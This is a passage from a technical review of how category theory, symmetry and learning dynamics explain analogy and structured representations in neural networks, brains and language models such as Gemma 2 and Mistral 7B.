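This second mapping works only because Ott and Jäkel leave out that planets attract each other and that Venus is heavier than Mars. If the category included either fact, the pair (Venus, Mars) would map to (electron, electron), and the electron would have to attract or outweigh itself. A modeller would then have to drop the fact or one of the planets, which would make the mapping a partial functor. Ott and Jäkel already need a partial functor for the attribute "hot", because the sun is hot but the atom has no matching attribute. They consider "attracts itself" as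 a match, but it is false of the nucleus. Composing two partial functors does not always give another partial functor, so a chain of good analogies may not be an analogy.

Each analogy also produces two more categories. The core contains only the matched parts of the two domains. The blend joins the domains along the match. In this example, the blend keeps "hot" and merges Mars, Venus and the electron into one.

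Ott and Jäkel wrote out both categories by hand and have not yet written a program that searches for functors. They suggest that such a program could rank analogies by how many arrows each one transfers. Whether a trained network can find a functor between two domains by itself is a separate question.

### Levels of description

Mapping Mars and Venus to the same electron discards the difference between them. In *Symmetry as a common origin of hierarchical emergence and abstraction* (*Science Advances*, November 2026), Rosas explains when parts of a system can be merged this way without making predictions worse.

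An earlier version, *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025), illustrates the theory with a classic model of a gas. Particles move between two connected chambers, and at each step at most one randomly chosen particle switches sides. With four particles there are 16 arrangements. Renumbering the particles does not affect the probabilities, so the process is equivariant:

p(g·x′ | g·x) = p(x′ | x),

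where x is the present arrangement, x′ the next one and g a renumbering. The orbit of an arrangement contains every arrangement with the same number of particles in the left chamber. If q is the probability that some particle moves and three particles are on the left, the number on the left falls with probability 3q/4 and rises with probability q/4, whichever three they are. Knowing which particles are where does not improve a prediction of the next count. Rosas proves that the orbits of an equivariant process always form a self-contained level of this kind.

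Subgroups give intermediate levels. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the renumberings that only swap particles 1 and 2, or 3 and 4, or both pairs.

| Permitted renumberings | What the description records | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| None | The chamber of each particle | 16 |
| Within each pair | The number on the left from each pair | 9 |
| Any | The total number on the left | 5 |

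Each level is a coarser version of the one above it in the table, and its current state is enough to predict its future. Two different subgroups may give the same level, so there can be fewer levels than subgroups.

Rosas also tested the idea on a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that settles into one of its stored patterns. The network had 20 × 20 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in all eight rotations and reflections. Merging all eight versions of each letter leaves only which letter the network is recalling. Merging only the rotations also keeps whether the letter is mirrored. Rosas used the value of each description at one time to predict its value 250 steps later. This worked much better for descriptions based on symmetry than for random groupings with the same number of categories.

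The same merging helps an observer who sees the system only through noisy measurements. With 40 particles, a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would take about two weeks to update the probability of every arrangement once, but only a few femtoseconds to update the probabilities of the 41 possible counts. In this example, though, an observer who keeps only the total of the noisy readings estimates the count less accurately than one who uses every reading.

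The theory also suggests why the solar system can match an atom that has fewer parts. Swapping Mars and Venus is a symmetry of the simplified description, and treating interchangeable planets as one leaves a centre and something that revolves around it, which is also the form of the atom. Such an analogy is a level of description that two domains share. Symmetry is enough to produce a self-contained level, but Rosas notes that some levels arise without it. Real planets differ in mass, so the swap is a symmetry only after someone has decided which differences to ignore.

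### From lists to networks

Gavranović and colleagues want to use category theory to build a single theory of neural network architectures. Researchers usually describe a network either by the constraints it must satisfy, such as equivariance, or by the sequence of operations it performs. Categorical deep learning is meant to connect the two descriptions, including for constraints that do not come from a group.

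Their treatment of lists shows how this works. A list is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. Suppose a function f turns lists into numbers and respects this structure. Its value for a whole list must then depend only on the first item a and on its value for the rest of the list, l:

f(a followed by l) = step(a, f(l)).

This is another commuting square. Attaching the item and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then using "step" to combine the item with the result. If f adds up a list of numbers, "step" is addition, so f(3, 5, 2) = 3 + f(5, 2) = 3 + 7 = 10. If "step" is a small trainable network, f is a recurrent network, which uses the same weights for every item. The structure of lists makes a recurrent network share weights over time, just as shifts make a convolution share them across positions. Trees similarly lead to networks that combine the branches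 of a sentence.

Maruyama (2025), in *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, defines layers for a much wider range of categories. Each object has its own space of features, and each arrow has a rule for carrying features from one object to another. The network has one map per object, and all the squares must commute. The basic layer, a category convolution, computes the output at an object as a weighted sum of features carried along all the arrows that point to it, with the weights constrained so that the squares commute. When the category is a group, this is the kind of sum a group convolution computes.

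Maruyama proves a universal approximation theorem for these networks, showing that a network of finite depth can come as close as desired to any continuous map that satisfies the squares. The constraint therefore rules out only the maps it is meant to exclude. Such theorems do not establish how large the network must be or whether training will find the right weights.

Maruyama's 2026 conference paper, which shares the title *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* with the textbook chapter, covers data arranged in an order, such as a graph in which each node lies below the edges that touch it. Its theorem also applies to sheaf networks, which store a vector at each node and edge and use matrices to compare them, and the result is new for these networks. It also shows that networks that keep track of where each message came from can approximate every map of this kind if they have enough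 layers for information to cross the graph, while networks whose nodes only add up unlabelled messages from their neighbours cannot. Mašulović proves a related theorem for coalgebras, structures that describe how a system's state unfolds over time.

### Recognising activities from motion sensors

Maruyama (2025), in *Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition*, applies these ideas to a standard dataset of accelerometer and gyroscope recordings, from which a program has to decide which of six activities a person is doing. Each recording has 128 time steps, and each sensor measures along three axes.

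The category combines a group with a hierarchy. The group contains shifts in time and changes in the strength of each sensor's signal. The hierarchy maps a sensor's three axes to the overall magnitude of its signal, and the two magnitudes to a total. The map from axes to magnitude has no inverse, since the readings (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both have magnitude 5. But it forms a commuting square with a change in strength. Doubling (3, 4, 0) gives (6, 8, 0), whose magnitude is 10, and doubling the magnitude 5 also gives 10.

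The method computes its features in three steps:

1. It divides each sensor's signal by its overall strength, so a stronger or weaker sensor gives the same result.
2. It replaces the three axes with their magnitude, which does not change when the device turns.
3. It records how strongly each of the 24 lowest frequencies occurs in the magnitude. A shift in time changes where each wave starts but not its strength.

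A simple classifier then predicts the activity from these features. Maruyama trained the classifier on undistorted recordings and tested it on distorted ones. The distortions shifted each recording by up to 18 time steps, multiplied each sensor's signal by a factor between 0.7 and 1.4, and rotated each sensor's axes at random. The table gives the average accuracy over five sets of distortions.

| Features | Number of features | Accuracy |
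|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 768 | 17.7% |
| Group only | 144 | 44.1% |
| Hierarchy only | 48 | 59.0% |
| Group and hierarchy | 74 | 64.2% |

With six activities, classification from the raw readings was little better than guessing. The improvement is large, but Maruyama chose distortions that the features ignore by design, and no competing method trained on distorted copies of the recordings. The experiment separates the group from the hierarchy less cleanly than the table's labels suggest, because the "hierarchy only" version also used frequency strengths and so ignored shifts in time.

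The experiment is weak evidence that categories are necessary. The hierarchy helped mainly because magnitudes do not change under rotation, and rotations form a group. A designer could have chosen the same features without category theory, and Maruyama describes them as classical signal processing. The method also computes its features with a fixed formula, so the experiment did not train a category-equivariant network.

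### Do brains and vision networks preserve the same changes?

Commuting squares can also be used for measurement. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, asks whether a person's visual system and an image network respond in matching ways when one picture replaces another. Standard methods compare how the two systems respond to each picture or how they group a set of pictures.

The data are brain scans of five people who looked at photographs of objects, along with the activations of three image networks for the same photographs. Kamitani describes the change from one picture to another as a difference between two vectors in a third space, which comes from a separate model. The comparison has four steps:

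1. One linear map predicts how the change in the picture alters the image network's activations.
2. Another linear map predicts how the same change alters brain activity, and a third translates that prediction into the network's activations.
3. The score is the average distance between the two results, divided by the distance that remains after shuffling the pairs of pictures. A score of 0 means that the square commutes perfectly, and 1 is the level of chance.
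4. The procedure repeats the test from the network to the brain and averages the two scores.

Kamitani can limit the test to one kind of change, such as from an inanimate object to an animal.

In an artificial test, each stimulus had five independent properties. One model kept only the two that described position, and another kept only the remaining three. A standard measure of similarity gave both models 0.99. Kamitani's score was 0.02 for the properties a model kept and about 0.57 for those it lost.

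In the brain data, the square came closest to commuting for changes between animate and inanimate objects, with a score of 0.39. The next best was texture at 0.52, and real-world size scored 0.72. Changes in brightness and fine detail matched best between early visual areas and early network layers, while changes in animacy and size matched best between higher visual areas and later layers. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of the labels produced as strong a contrast.

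In the artificial test, a model that had lost all five properties scored about 0.58 instead of 1, so scores between 0.5 and 0.7 in the brain data may be weaker evidence of a match than they look. Animacy's lead also depends on the third of Kamitani's three spaces. Two of the three did not represent some of the properties well enough for a valid test, but the averages include them. In the only space that passed for all six main properties, animacy scored 0.37 and texture 0.40.

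Kamitani's method does not enforce two conditions that a functor must meet, which are sending "no change" to the identity and combined changes to combined maps. Kamitani calls the use of category theory an operational analogy. The study also covers only one dataset.

### Language or tool

Many people who know category theory doubt that it is very useful in applications. The blog post *Category theory for data science* (2019) is cautiously optimistic about the subject but sceptical of most claims to have found useful applications, and suggests that many only recast simpler tools. Pierre R (2025), in *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*, relays a professor's question about whether category theory in AI only describes constructions more briefly or whether its theorems produce results.

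Several of the examples support the sceptics. Convolutions and recurrent networks existed long before anyone derived them from categories. The orbit square is one short equation, and a reader can check it without knowing what a functor is. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) similarly criticises categorical deep learning, from within the field, as typically descriptive, and proposes algorithms that derive an architecture from a set of logical rules.

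The theorems are the best evidence that category theory adds something new. Maruyama's covers groups, orders and graphs with one argument, and it gives a result for sheaf networks that researchers studying those networks had not proved. Kamitani's score is a new test that separates models a standard measure rates the same, but it keeps only the commuting square, and a researcher who knew only about equivariance could have proposed it. Other uses remain untested. *Alignment from equivariance III* (hamishtodd1, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes defining moral consistency by equivariance, using monoids because some changes to a moral question have no inverse, but it reports no test.

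These results do not yet show that the formalism improves transfer between domains. The theorems concern what a network can express, and the activity-recognition experiment used only one domain. A stronger experiment would train a network on relations that have no inverse, compare it with an ordinary network trained on augmented data, and test both on a second domain with the same structure but different surface features.

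## How ordinary networks line up two domains with the same structure

A functor can describe a match between two domains, but its definition doesn't include a way for a network to find one. An early sign that an ordinary network can find such a match came from one of the first demonstrations of back-propagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight should change during training.

### Two family trees

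*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used two invented families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The family trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. For example, Jennifer's father was Andrew, and the father of her counterpart Angela was Pierro. The network received a person and one of twelve relationships, such as "father" or "aunt", and had to name the relative.

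The input had a separate unit for each of the 24 people, so nothing marked Jennifer and Angela as similar. But all 24 units fed into the same six hidden units, so the network had to compress its representation of each person. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts in the two trees, then examined the weights leading into these six units. One unit mainly separated English from Italian people, and most of the others ignored this distinction. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Jennifer and Angela therefore had very similar internal representations. No unit encoded sex, probably because words such as "father" and "aunt" already determine the sex of the answer.

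Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it on the four remaining facts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Simple associations would have given the wrong answers, because in training the person in each test question had occurred with other people but never with the correct answer. In all four cases the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the better-known account of the experiment, reports that the network got all four right.

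Eight test answers are very few. They also don't establish transfer from one family to the other, because a missing fact about Jennifer might follow from other facts about the English family. The hidden units are better evidence because they show that the network used one code for both trees.

### Why gradient descent finds the common form

Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017), in *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dyamics in Neural Networks*, reduced the problem to four inputs and six outputs. The network receives a letter and has to mark which letters can come before it at the start of a word. R can follow P or D, and L can follow P or S. In the same way, the Greek letter ρ can follow π or δ, and λ can follow π or σ. The two alphabets share the four hidden units but no inputs or outputs. The only nonlinearity is a ReLU on the outputs.

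In about three quarters of the runs, the network found a solution close to the following, shown before the ReLU:

| Output | R | L | ρ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| S | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| π | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| δ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| σ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct answers. Subtracting column L from column R gives (0, 1, −1, 0, 1, −1), and subtracting column λ from column ρ gives the same result. The network therefore makes the same distinction for both alphabets, and the ReLU removes its effect on the alphabet not in use.

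The network learned in stages. After about 75 passes through the data, it gave every letter the same average answer. After about 140, it separated Latin from Greek letters but treated R and L alike. After about 400, it had solved the task.

A theory of networks without nonlinear functions explains this order. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, split the training data into modes. Each mode links a pattern over the inputs to a pattern over the outputs, and its strength s measures how much of the data it explains. A network with two weight matrices, starting from very small weights, learns a mode in a time of about

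(τ/s) · ln(s/ε),

where ε is the mode's small starting strength in the network and τ depends on the learning rate. Stronger modes come first. In the letter task, once the averages are subtracted, the contrast between Latin and Greek has strength √3, or about 1.7. The contrast between R and L and the contrast between ρ and λ each have strength 1, so the network learns them later. A network with only one weight matrix learns all the modes at about the same time.

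The shared code begins to form once the network has separated the alphabets. At that point, the network outputs ½ for both D and S, whether the input is R or L. For R, D is too low by ½ and S is too high by ½, and for L the errors are reversed. Suppose one hidden unit happens to respond positively to R and ρ and negatively to L and λ. Gradient descent changes each of the unit's output weights in proportion to that output's error times the unit's activity. Both the error and the activity change sign between R and L, so both letters raise the unit's weight to D and lower its weight to S. Likewise, ρ and λ raise its weight to δ and lower its weight to σ. The unit ends up controlling the same distinction in both alphabets, although no training example links them.

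A unit that responded positively to R and λ would instead match R with λ. This match is equally good because each alphabet has a symmetry that swaps its two input letters along with the outputs that distinguish them. The random starting weights determine which of the two matches the network learns.

The shared code has a cost. When the input is R, the unit raises D, as it should, but it also raises δ, which should be zero. If s now stands for the size of the shared signal, the squared error for each letter is

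2(½ − s)² + 2s².

A little sharing reduces the error, from 0.5 at s = 0 to 0.34 at s = 0.1. The error reaches its minimum of 0.25 at s = ¼ and then rises. A network without a ReLU can reach zero error only by separating the two alphabets again, and Lampinen and colleagues saw the shared signal appear in such a network and then vanish. With a ReLU, the network can lower all the Greek outputs by ½ whenever the input is Latin. This keeps the unwanted signal from rising above zero, so s can grow to ½.

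Sharing also saves hidden units. Two are enough if, for example, the letters have these internal representations:

- R = (1, 0) and L = (0, 1)
- ρ = (0, −1) and λ = (−1, 0)

The output D depends on the first number, S on the second and P on their sum. The outputs σ, δ and π depend on the same three quantities with the sign reversed. Adding (−1, −1) to R gives ρ, and adding it to L gives λ, so the same vector takes each Latin letter to its Greek counterpart. A network without a ReLU needs at least three hidden units for this task.

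Lampinen and colleagues then returned to the family trees, but gave each language its own relationship units, as if one family used "uncle" and the other "zio". Hinton's network had used the same input units for English and Italian relationships, which built in the fact that "father" meant the same in both families. Separate units make a second match possible, in which one tree is flipped left to right and every man corresponds to a woman. In each of 100 runs, the researchers split the weights leading into the hidden layer into twelve modes and checked whether each mode treated counterparts alike. A median of four modes did so for the intended match, and the numbers were similar for the flipped match. Every run had at least three modes that fitted one match or the other.

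The network therefore often encoded parts of two incompatible analogies at once. The study measured this internal code but did not test whether it helped the network answer unseen questions.

### Predicting a match that training left out

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) directly tested the matching of two domains. They created two sets of arbitrary symbols, called entities. In the first set, every ordered pair of entities has a randomly chosen relation. The second set copies this pattern, so if relation 57 leads from entity 1 to entity 2, it also leads from entity 1's counterpart to entity 2's counterpart. The researchers call the map from one set to the other a functor because it preserves every relation.

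A small Transformer trained on three kinds of sequence and had to predict the last symbol of each:

1. An atomic fact gives an entity, a relation and the entity that the relation leads to.
2. A compositional fact gives an entity, two relations and the entity reached by following both.
3. An analogical fact gives an entity from the first set, a special symbol f and the entity's counterpart in the second set.

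The researchers left a tenth of the compositional facts and a tenth of the analogical facts out of training. To predict a missing counterpart, the network has to use the relations, because it has never seen that pair together. All the entities do occur in training, unlike in the task Mitchell and Bowers studied, where the test words were completely new.

The standard network had one layer, one attention head and internal representations of 128 numbers. It always memorised the training facts first, then learned to combine relations it had not seen together, and finally learned to predict missing counterparts. Predicting counterparts depended much more on the training conditions than combining relations did.

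| Condition | Combining relations | Predicting counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 different relations | Learned | Not learned |
| 1,000 different relations | Learned | Learned, then gradually lost |
| 90% of the matches left out | Little affected | Not learned |
| Many atomic facts removed | Still learned | Not learned |
| Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 | Learned | Learned sooner |
| Weight decay of 1 | Learned | Not learned |
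| Internal representations of 64 numbers | Learned more slowly | Almost never learned |
| Internal representations of 512 numbers | Learned faster | Harder to learn than with 128 or 256 |

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, which usually discourages memorisation. Moderate decay helped here, but with strong decay the networks could still combine relations and could no longer make analogies. Larger networks were not reliably better. Deeper networks did worse at the standard learning rate, but did well once the researchers adjusted it.

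The number of relations matters because entities have no features of their own and can be distinguished only by their relations. With the standard 10,000 relations and ten entities in each set, most relations in a set occur only once, so each of these nearly identifies the pair it connects. With 100 relations, many occur several times and are less informative.

This feature also makes the task easier than most analogies, because both sets use the same symbols for their relations and the network does not have to discover which relations correspond. Lampinen and colleagues removed the shared symbols from the family trees, while Minegishi and colleagues kept them. The main test is also small. Twenty entities form only ten matches, so leaving out a tenth means testing one match per run, and the researchers averaged three runs. The same ability also appeared with 100 entities, divided into two,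 four or five sets with a separate symbol for each map. It appeared fastest with five sets, probably because each set then had fewer entities.

### Align, then add

An embedding is the learned vector with which a network represents a symbol at its input. Minegishi and colleagues tracked the embeddings of counterparts during training with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

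Here hᵢ is the embedding of entity i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if entities i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy is therefore the sum of squared distances between counterparts, and is low when they lie close together.

Suppose the first set contains a₁ = (0, 0), a₂ = (2, 0) and a₃ = (0, 2), and their counterparts start at random positions.

| Counterpart | Before training | Squared distance | After training | Squared distance |
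|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | (3, 1) | 10 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| b₂ | (−1, 2) | 13 | (3, 1) | 2 |
| b₃ | (1, −2) | 17 | (1, 3) | 2 |

Counting each pair once, the energy falls from 40 to 6. After training, the second triangle is a copy of the first, shifted by (1, 1). The network can learn the shift f = (1, 1) from the matches a₁–b₁ and a₂–b₂. Adding it to a₃ gives (1, 3), which is b₃, even if the training data never included that match. Before training, no single shift would map the first triangle onto the second, because the shift from a₁ to b₁ is (3, 1) and the shift from a₂ to b₂ is (−3, 2).

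The trained Transformer worked in roughly this way. When it processed the symbol f, its attention head copied information about the source entity to that position, and the layer added the result to the internal representation of f. The sum approximated the target:

target ≈ source + f.

The researchers checked this by measuring the cosine of the angle between f and the step from source to target, which is 1 when the two point the same way. They took the source from the embeddings and the target from the matrix the network uses to choose its output symbol. This cosine rose along with the network's accuracy. Dirichlet energy fell and attention from f to the source rose before accuracy improved. In the runs with 1,000 relations, where the network later lost the ability, the energy went back up.

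The energy alone is an imperfect sign of alignment. Halving every embedding divides the energy by four without changing the arrangement. In the example above, moving the second triangle to an offset of (10, 10) from the first would raise the energy to 600, but adding a single vector would still give every counterpart exactly. Minegishi and colleagues note that the energy can rise late in training because embeddings grow. The cosine is the more direct test of addition.

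They also trained a probe, a simple model that reads information out of the embeddings. It scored whether a relation holds between two entities as x·Wy, where x and y are their embeddings and W is a learned matrix. If W does not interact with the direction f (Wf and Wᵀf are both zero), then (x + f)·W(y + f) equals x·Wy, so moving both entities to their counterparts doesn't change the score. This equality is the commuting condition for a map between domains, written in terms of vectors. The probe was 81 percent accurate, and W interacted less with f as training continued.

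Most of this evidence is correlational. The researchers saw several quantities change together but did not edit the embeddings to test whether the predictions would change too. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test in Llama by swapping activations.

The task is also cleaner than real analogies. Accuracy on missing matches fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of the copied relations with random ones. They also removed the symbol f and had the network complete a group of three entities in the second set to match a group in the first. The network could still learn this, but its accuracy levelled off at a lower value.

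### Parallel coding in the brain

The two triangles in the example form parallelograms, like those researchers have found among word vectors. The step from a₁ to b₁ equals the step from a₂ to b₂ exactly when the step from a₁ to a₂ equals the step from b₁ to b₂. Neuroscientists use the second equality to measure abstraction, because it shows whether the brain represents a distinction the same way in two settings.

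Suppose two neurons respond to blue with activity (1, 2) and to green with (3, 2), so the step from blue to green is (2, 0). If they respond to pink with (1, 5) and to khaki with (3, 5), the step from pink to khaki is also (2, 0). The two steps are parallel, with a cosine of 1. A classifier that separates blue from green by whether the first neuron's activity exceeds 2 will also separate pink from khaki. If the neurons instead responded to pink with (2, 4) and to khaki with (2, 6), the cosine would be 0 and the same classifier would fail, although the neurons would still distinguish the two colours.

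The code in monkeys' brains that Higgins and colleagues cited is of this kind. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, found it for several variables at once. The neural activity also remained high-dimensional, so it could support many other distinctions. Their simulated neural networks developed similar representations.

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) followed such a code as it formed. They showed two monkeys a colour and then a shape. A blue square or a green diamond led to a reward, and the other two combinations did not. After the monkeys had learned this, the researchers added pink and khaki, which followed the same rule.

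The researchers trained a classifier on neural activity to distinguish the two colours of one pair, then tested it on the other pair. It was more accurate late in learning than early on. Classifiers trained and tested on the same pair were equally accurate throughout, so learning had aligned the two codes rather than added information about colour. Early on, an individual neuron's preference within one pair did not predict its preference within the other (correlation −0.15), but by the end it did (0.37). Expected reward cannot explain this result, because the researchers measured the activity before the shape appeared.

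The monkeys also adapted to the new colours faster than they had to the original ones. They were already faster in the first three sessions with the new colours, before the colour codes had fully aligned. The code for the rewarded combinations is a better candidate for the cause because it generalised across the pairs from the start, although at that stage the animals' expectation of a reward could also produce that code.

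People show a comparable effect with larger structures. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex with consolidation* reports brain scans of people who had learned two networks of connected objects, with different objects in each. Brain regions usually respond less to something that resembles what came just before. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the response to an object from one network depended on how close its position was to the position of the preceding object in the other network.

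### From layer to layer in Gemma and Llama

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same geometry in Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google, using the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. These models had finished training, so the researchers put the whole puzzle into the prompt. Without the markers that surrounded each number, it reads as follows:

```
1 a 2, 1 b 3.   6 a 4, 6 b 7.   1 ~ 6, 3 ~ ?
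```

Relation a leads from 1 to 2 and from 6 to 4, while relation b leads from 1 to 3 and from 6 to 7. If 1 corresponds to 6, then 3 corresponds to 7. The researchers deliberately mixed up the numbers because a model could have found the answer by adding 3 if the second set had been 4, 5 and 6 in order.

Counterparts moved closer together during training in the small Transformer, and from layer to layer in Gemma 2. The Dirichlet energy between the internal representations of counterparts began to fall in Gemma 2's later layers, and the probability of the correct answer rose at about the same point. The researchers estimated that probability with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to each intermediate layer. They repeated the measurement in Gemma 2 9B with a trained probe, which usually detected the answer earlier.

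When the prompt contained more entities, the probability of the correct answer peaked in later layers. Llama models showed the same relation between energy and accuracy. Gemma 2 9B also showed it on E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language. For E-KAR, the researchers compared the internal representations of the source pair and the correct answer pair.

This evidence is weaker than that from the small Transformer. Representations change from layer to layer for many reasons, and the researchers did not test whether counterparts still move closer together when a model answers incorrectly. They also did not report an f vector for these models, so the results support alignment more than addition.

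### Changing the surface

A model that matches domains by their relations should give the same answer when only the notation changes. Minegishi and colleagues tried four versions of their prompt on the smaller Gemma 2 model.

| Version of the prompt | Probability of the correct answer | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 74% | Correct |
| Each counterpart is 3 higher | 71% | Correct |
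| Relations renamed r12 and r23, and f instead of ~ | 27% | 6 (wrong) |
| No markers around the numbers | 9% | 6 (wrong) |

The last two versions have the same structure as the main one, but in both, the most likely answer was the number that had just appeared as the counterpart of 1. The model seems to have repeated a recent match instead of working out a new one. The researchers suggest that letters such as e, r and f carry associations from the training text, and that the markers help the model keep track of the entities. These results come from one puzzle and one small model. The layer-by-layer results come from the main version, so they describe a case where the notation happened to suit the model.

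Larger models have shown a similar sensitivity. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy. One kind uses strings of letters, where "abcd" changes to "abce" and the solver has to change "ijkl" in the same way. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and GPT models versions of these problems that were unlikely to resemble anything in the training text, for example with the alphabet in a new order. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), they report that people stayed accurate on the simple problems while the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. On analogies between stories, the order of the answer choices affected the models but not the people.

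Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that problems with a reordered alphabet also require counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which language models do badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. GPT-4 could solve such problems when they let it write and run code. The dispute is partly about what counts as analogical ability. A model that finds the right correspondence but miscounts has still recognised the shared structure, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from a model that has not.

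These tests used models that are now several generations old, so their scores do not describe current systems.

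## Why circles and other symmetric shapes appear in learned representations

In the task of Minegishi and colleagues, shared relation symbols show which things correspond. Ordinary text has no such symbols, but language models trained on it still arrange some families of words in regular shapes.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the open language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for groups of related features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They grouped features that pointed in similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. In both models,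 the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and the plot for another showed the same for the months.

The researchers then tested whether models use these circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a linear map to read the day from its position on the circle, moved the internal representation to the point for another day, and replaced the rest of the representation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer.

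A model can also have the circles without being able to use them. GPT-2 has them but answered only 10 of 144 month questions correctly, while Mistral 7B answered 125 and Llama 3 8B answered 143.

### From word counts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to how often words occur near each other. They start with word embeddings from simple models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from these counts alone. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate probabilities. The normalised co-occurrence is

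Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry of M is 0 if its two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they occur together three times as often. Training such a model is nearly equivalent to choosing vectors whose dot products reproduce M. If the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce M exactly, the best choice keeps the eigenvectors v with the largest eigenvalues c, where Mv = cv. A word's coordinate along an eigenvector is the eigenvector's value at that word, multiplied by √c.

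Now take the part of M that covers the twelve months, numbered from 0 to 11. January and February occur together about as often as November and December, so to a good approximation each entry depends only on the gap d between the months. We can write it as C(d), where C(d) = C(12 − d) because the year wraps around. The matrix is then circulant, like the weight matrix for four sensors on a ring, and its eigenvectors are again waves. To check this, apply M to a wave that repeats k times a year, with the value cos(30°km) at month m:

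Σ C(d) cos(30°k(m + d)) = cos(30°km) · Σ C(d) cos(30°kd) − sin(30°km) · Σ C(d) sin(30°kd).

Each sum runs over the gaps from 0 to 11. The last sum is zero, because d and 12 − d have the same C but opposite sines. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

cₖ = Σ C(d) cos(30°kd).

The cosine and sine waves of frequency k have the same strength, so they form a pair. Month m has coordinates on this pair proportional to (cos(30°·k·m), sin(30°·k·m)). For k = 1, the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order.

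The once-a-year wave is strongest because nearby months occur together more often than distant ones. Suppose C(d) is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation, reaching 1/64 at six months. Then c₁ is 1.98, c₂ is 0.98, c₃ is 0.61, and the rest are smaller. Apart from a constant that is the same for every month, two-number vectors keep only the once-a-year pair, which gives the circle. A third number adds part of the twice-a-year pair, which raises the circle in two places and lowers it in two others, like the edge of a Pringle crisp.

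Karkada and colleagues checked these predictions on word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, where the co-occurrence of month names does fall off roughly exponentially with the gap between months. Historical years have the same kind of symmetry but do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve. The year embeddings followed the predicted curve, with kinks at the years of the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses far more than the surrounding years. The internal representations of the language model Gemma 2 2B had similar shapes for months and years.

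### Why the circle survives deletion

The circle of months does not come only from how often the months occur with each other. Karkada and colleagues set all the month–month entries of M to zero, as if the months occurred together only as often as chance predicts. This has much the same effect as deleting every sentence that names two months. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and vectors of 1,000 numbers, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

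Other words had supplied the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Each seasonal word i has a central date tᵢ and becomes more common around it:

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is a bump that averages to zero over the year. If words depend on one another only through the season, averaging over t gives

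P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) · (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on the gap between the two dates. The symmetry thus extends from the twelve months to the whole seasonal vocabulary.

The strength of the once-a-year wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only 144 entries. In the example where co-occurrence halves with each month, 1,200 seasonal words spread evenly over the year would give the wave a strength of almost 190. Setting those 144 entries to zero could change that by less than 3. The wave therefore survives, and January's place on it follows from how often January co-occurs with words such as "ski".

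This works only because the vectors are much shorter than the vocabulary. Vectors with one number per word could exactly reproduce the zeros in the deleted entries. Shorter vectors keep only the strongest patterns, which the rest of the vocabulary determines.

A small test supports this explanation. Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from the months and ten highly seasonal words, again with the month–month entries set to zero, and recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order.

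### Other groups give other shapes

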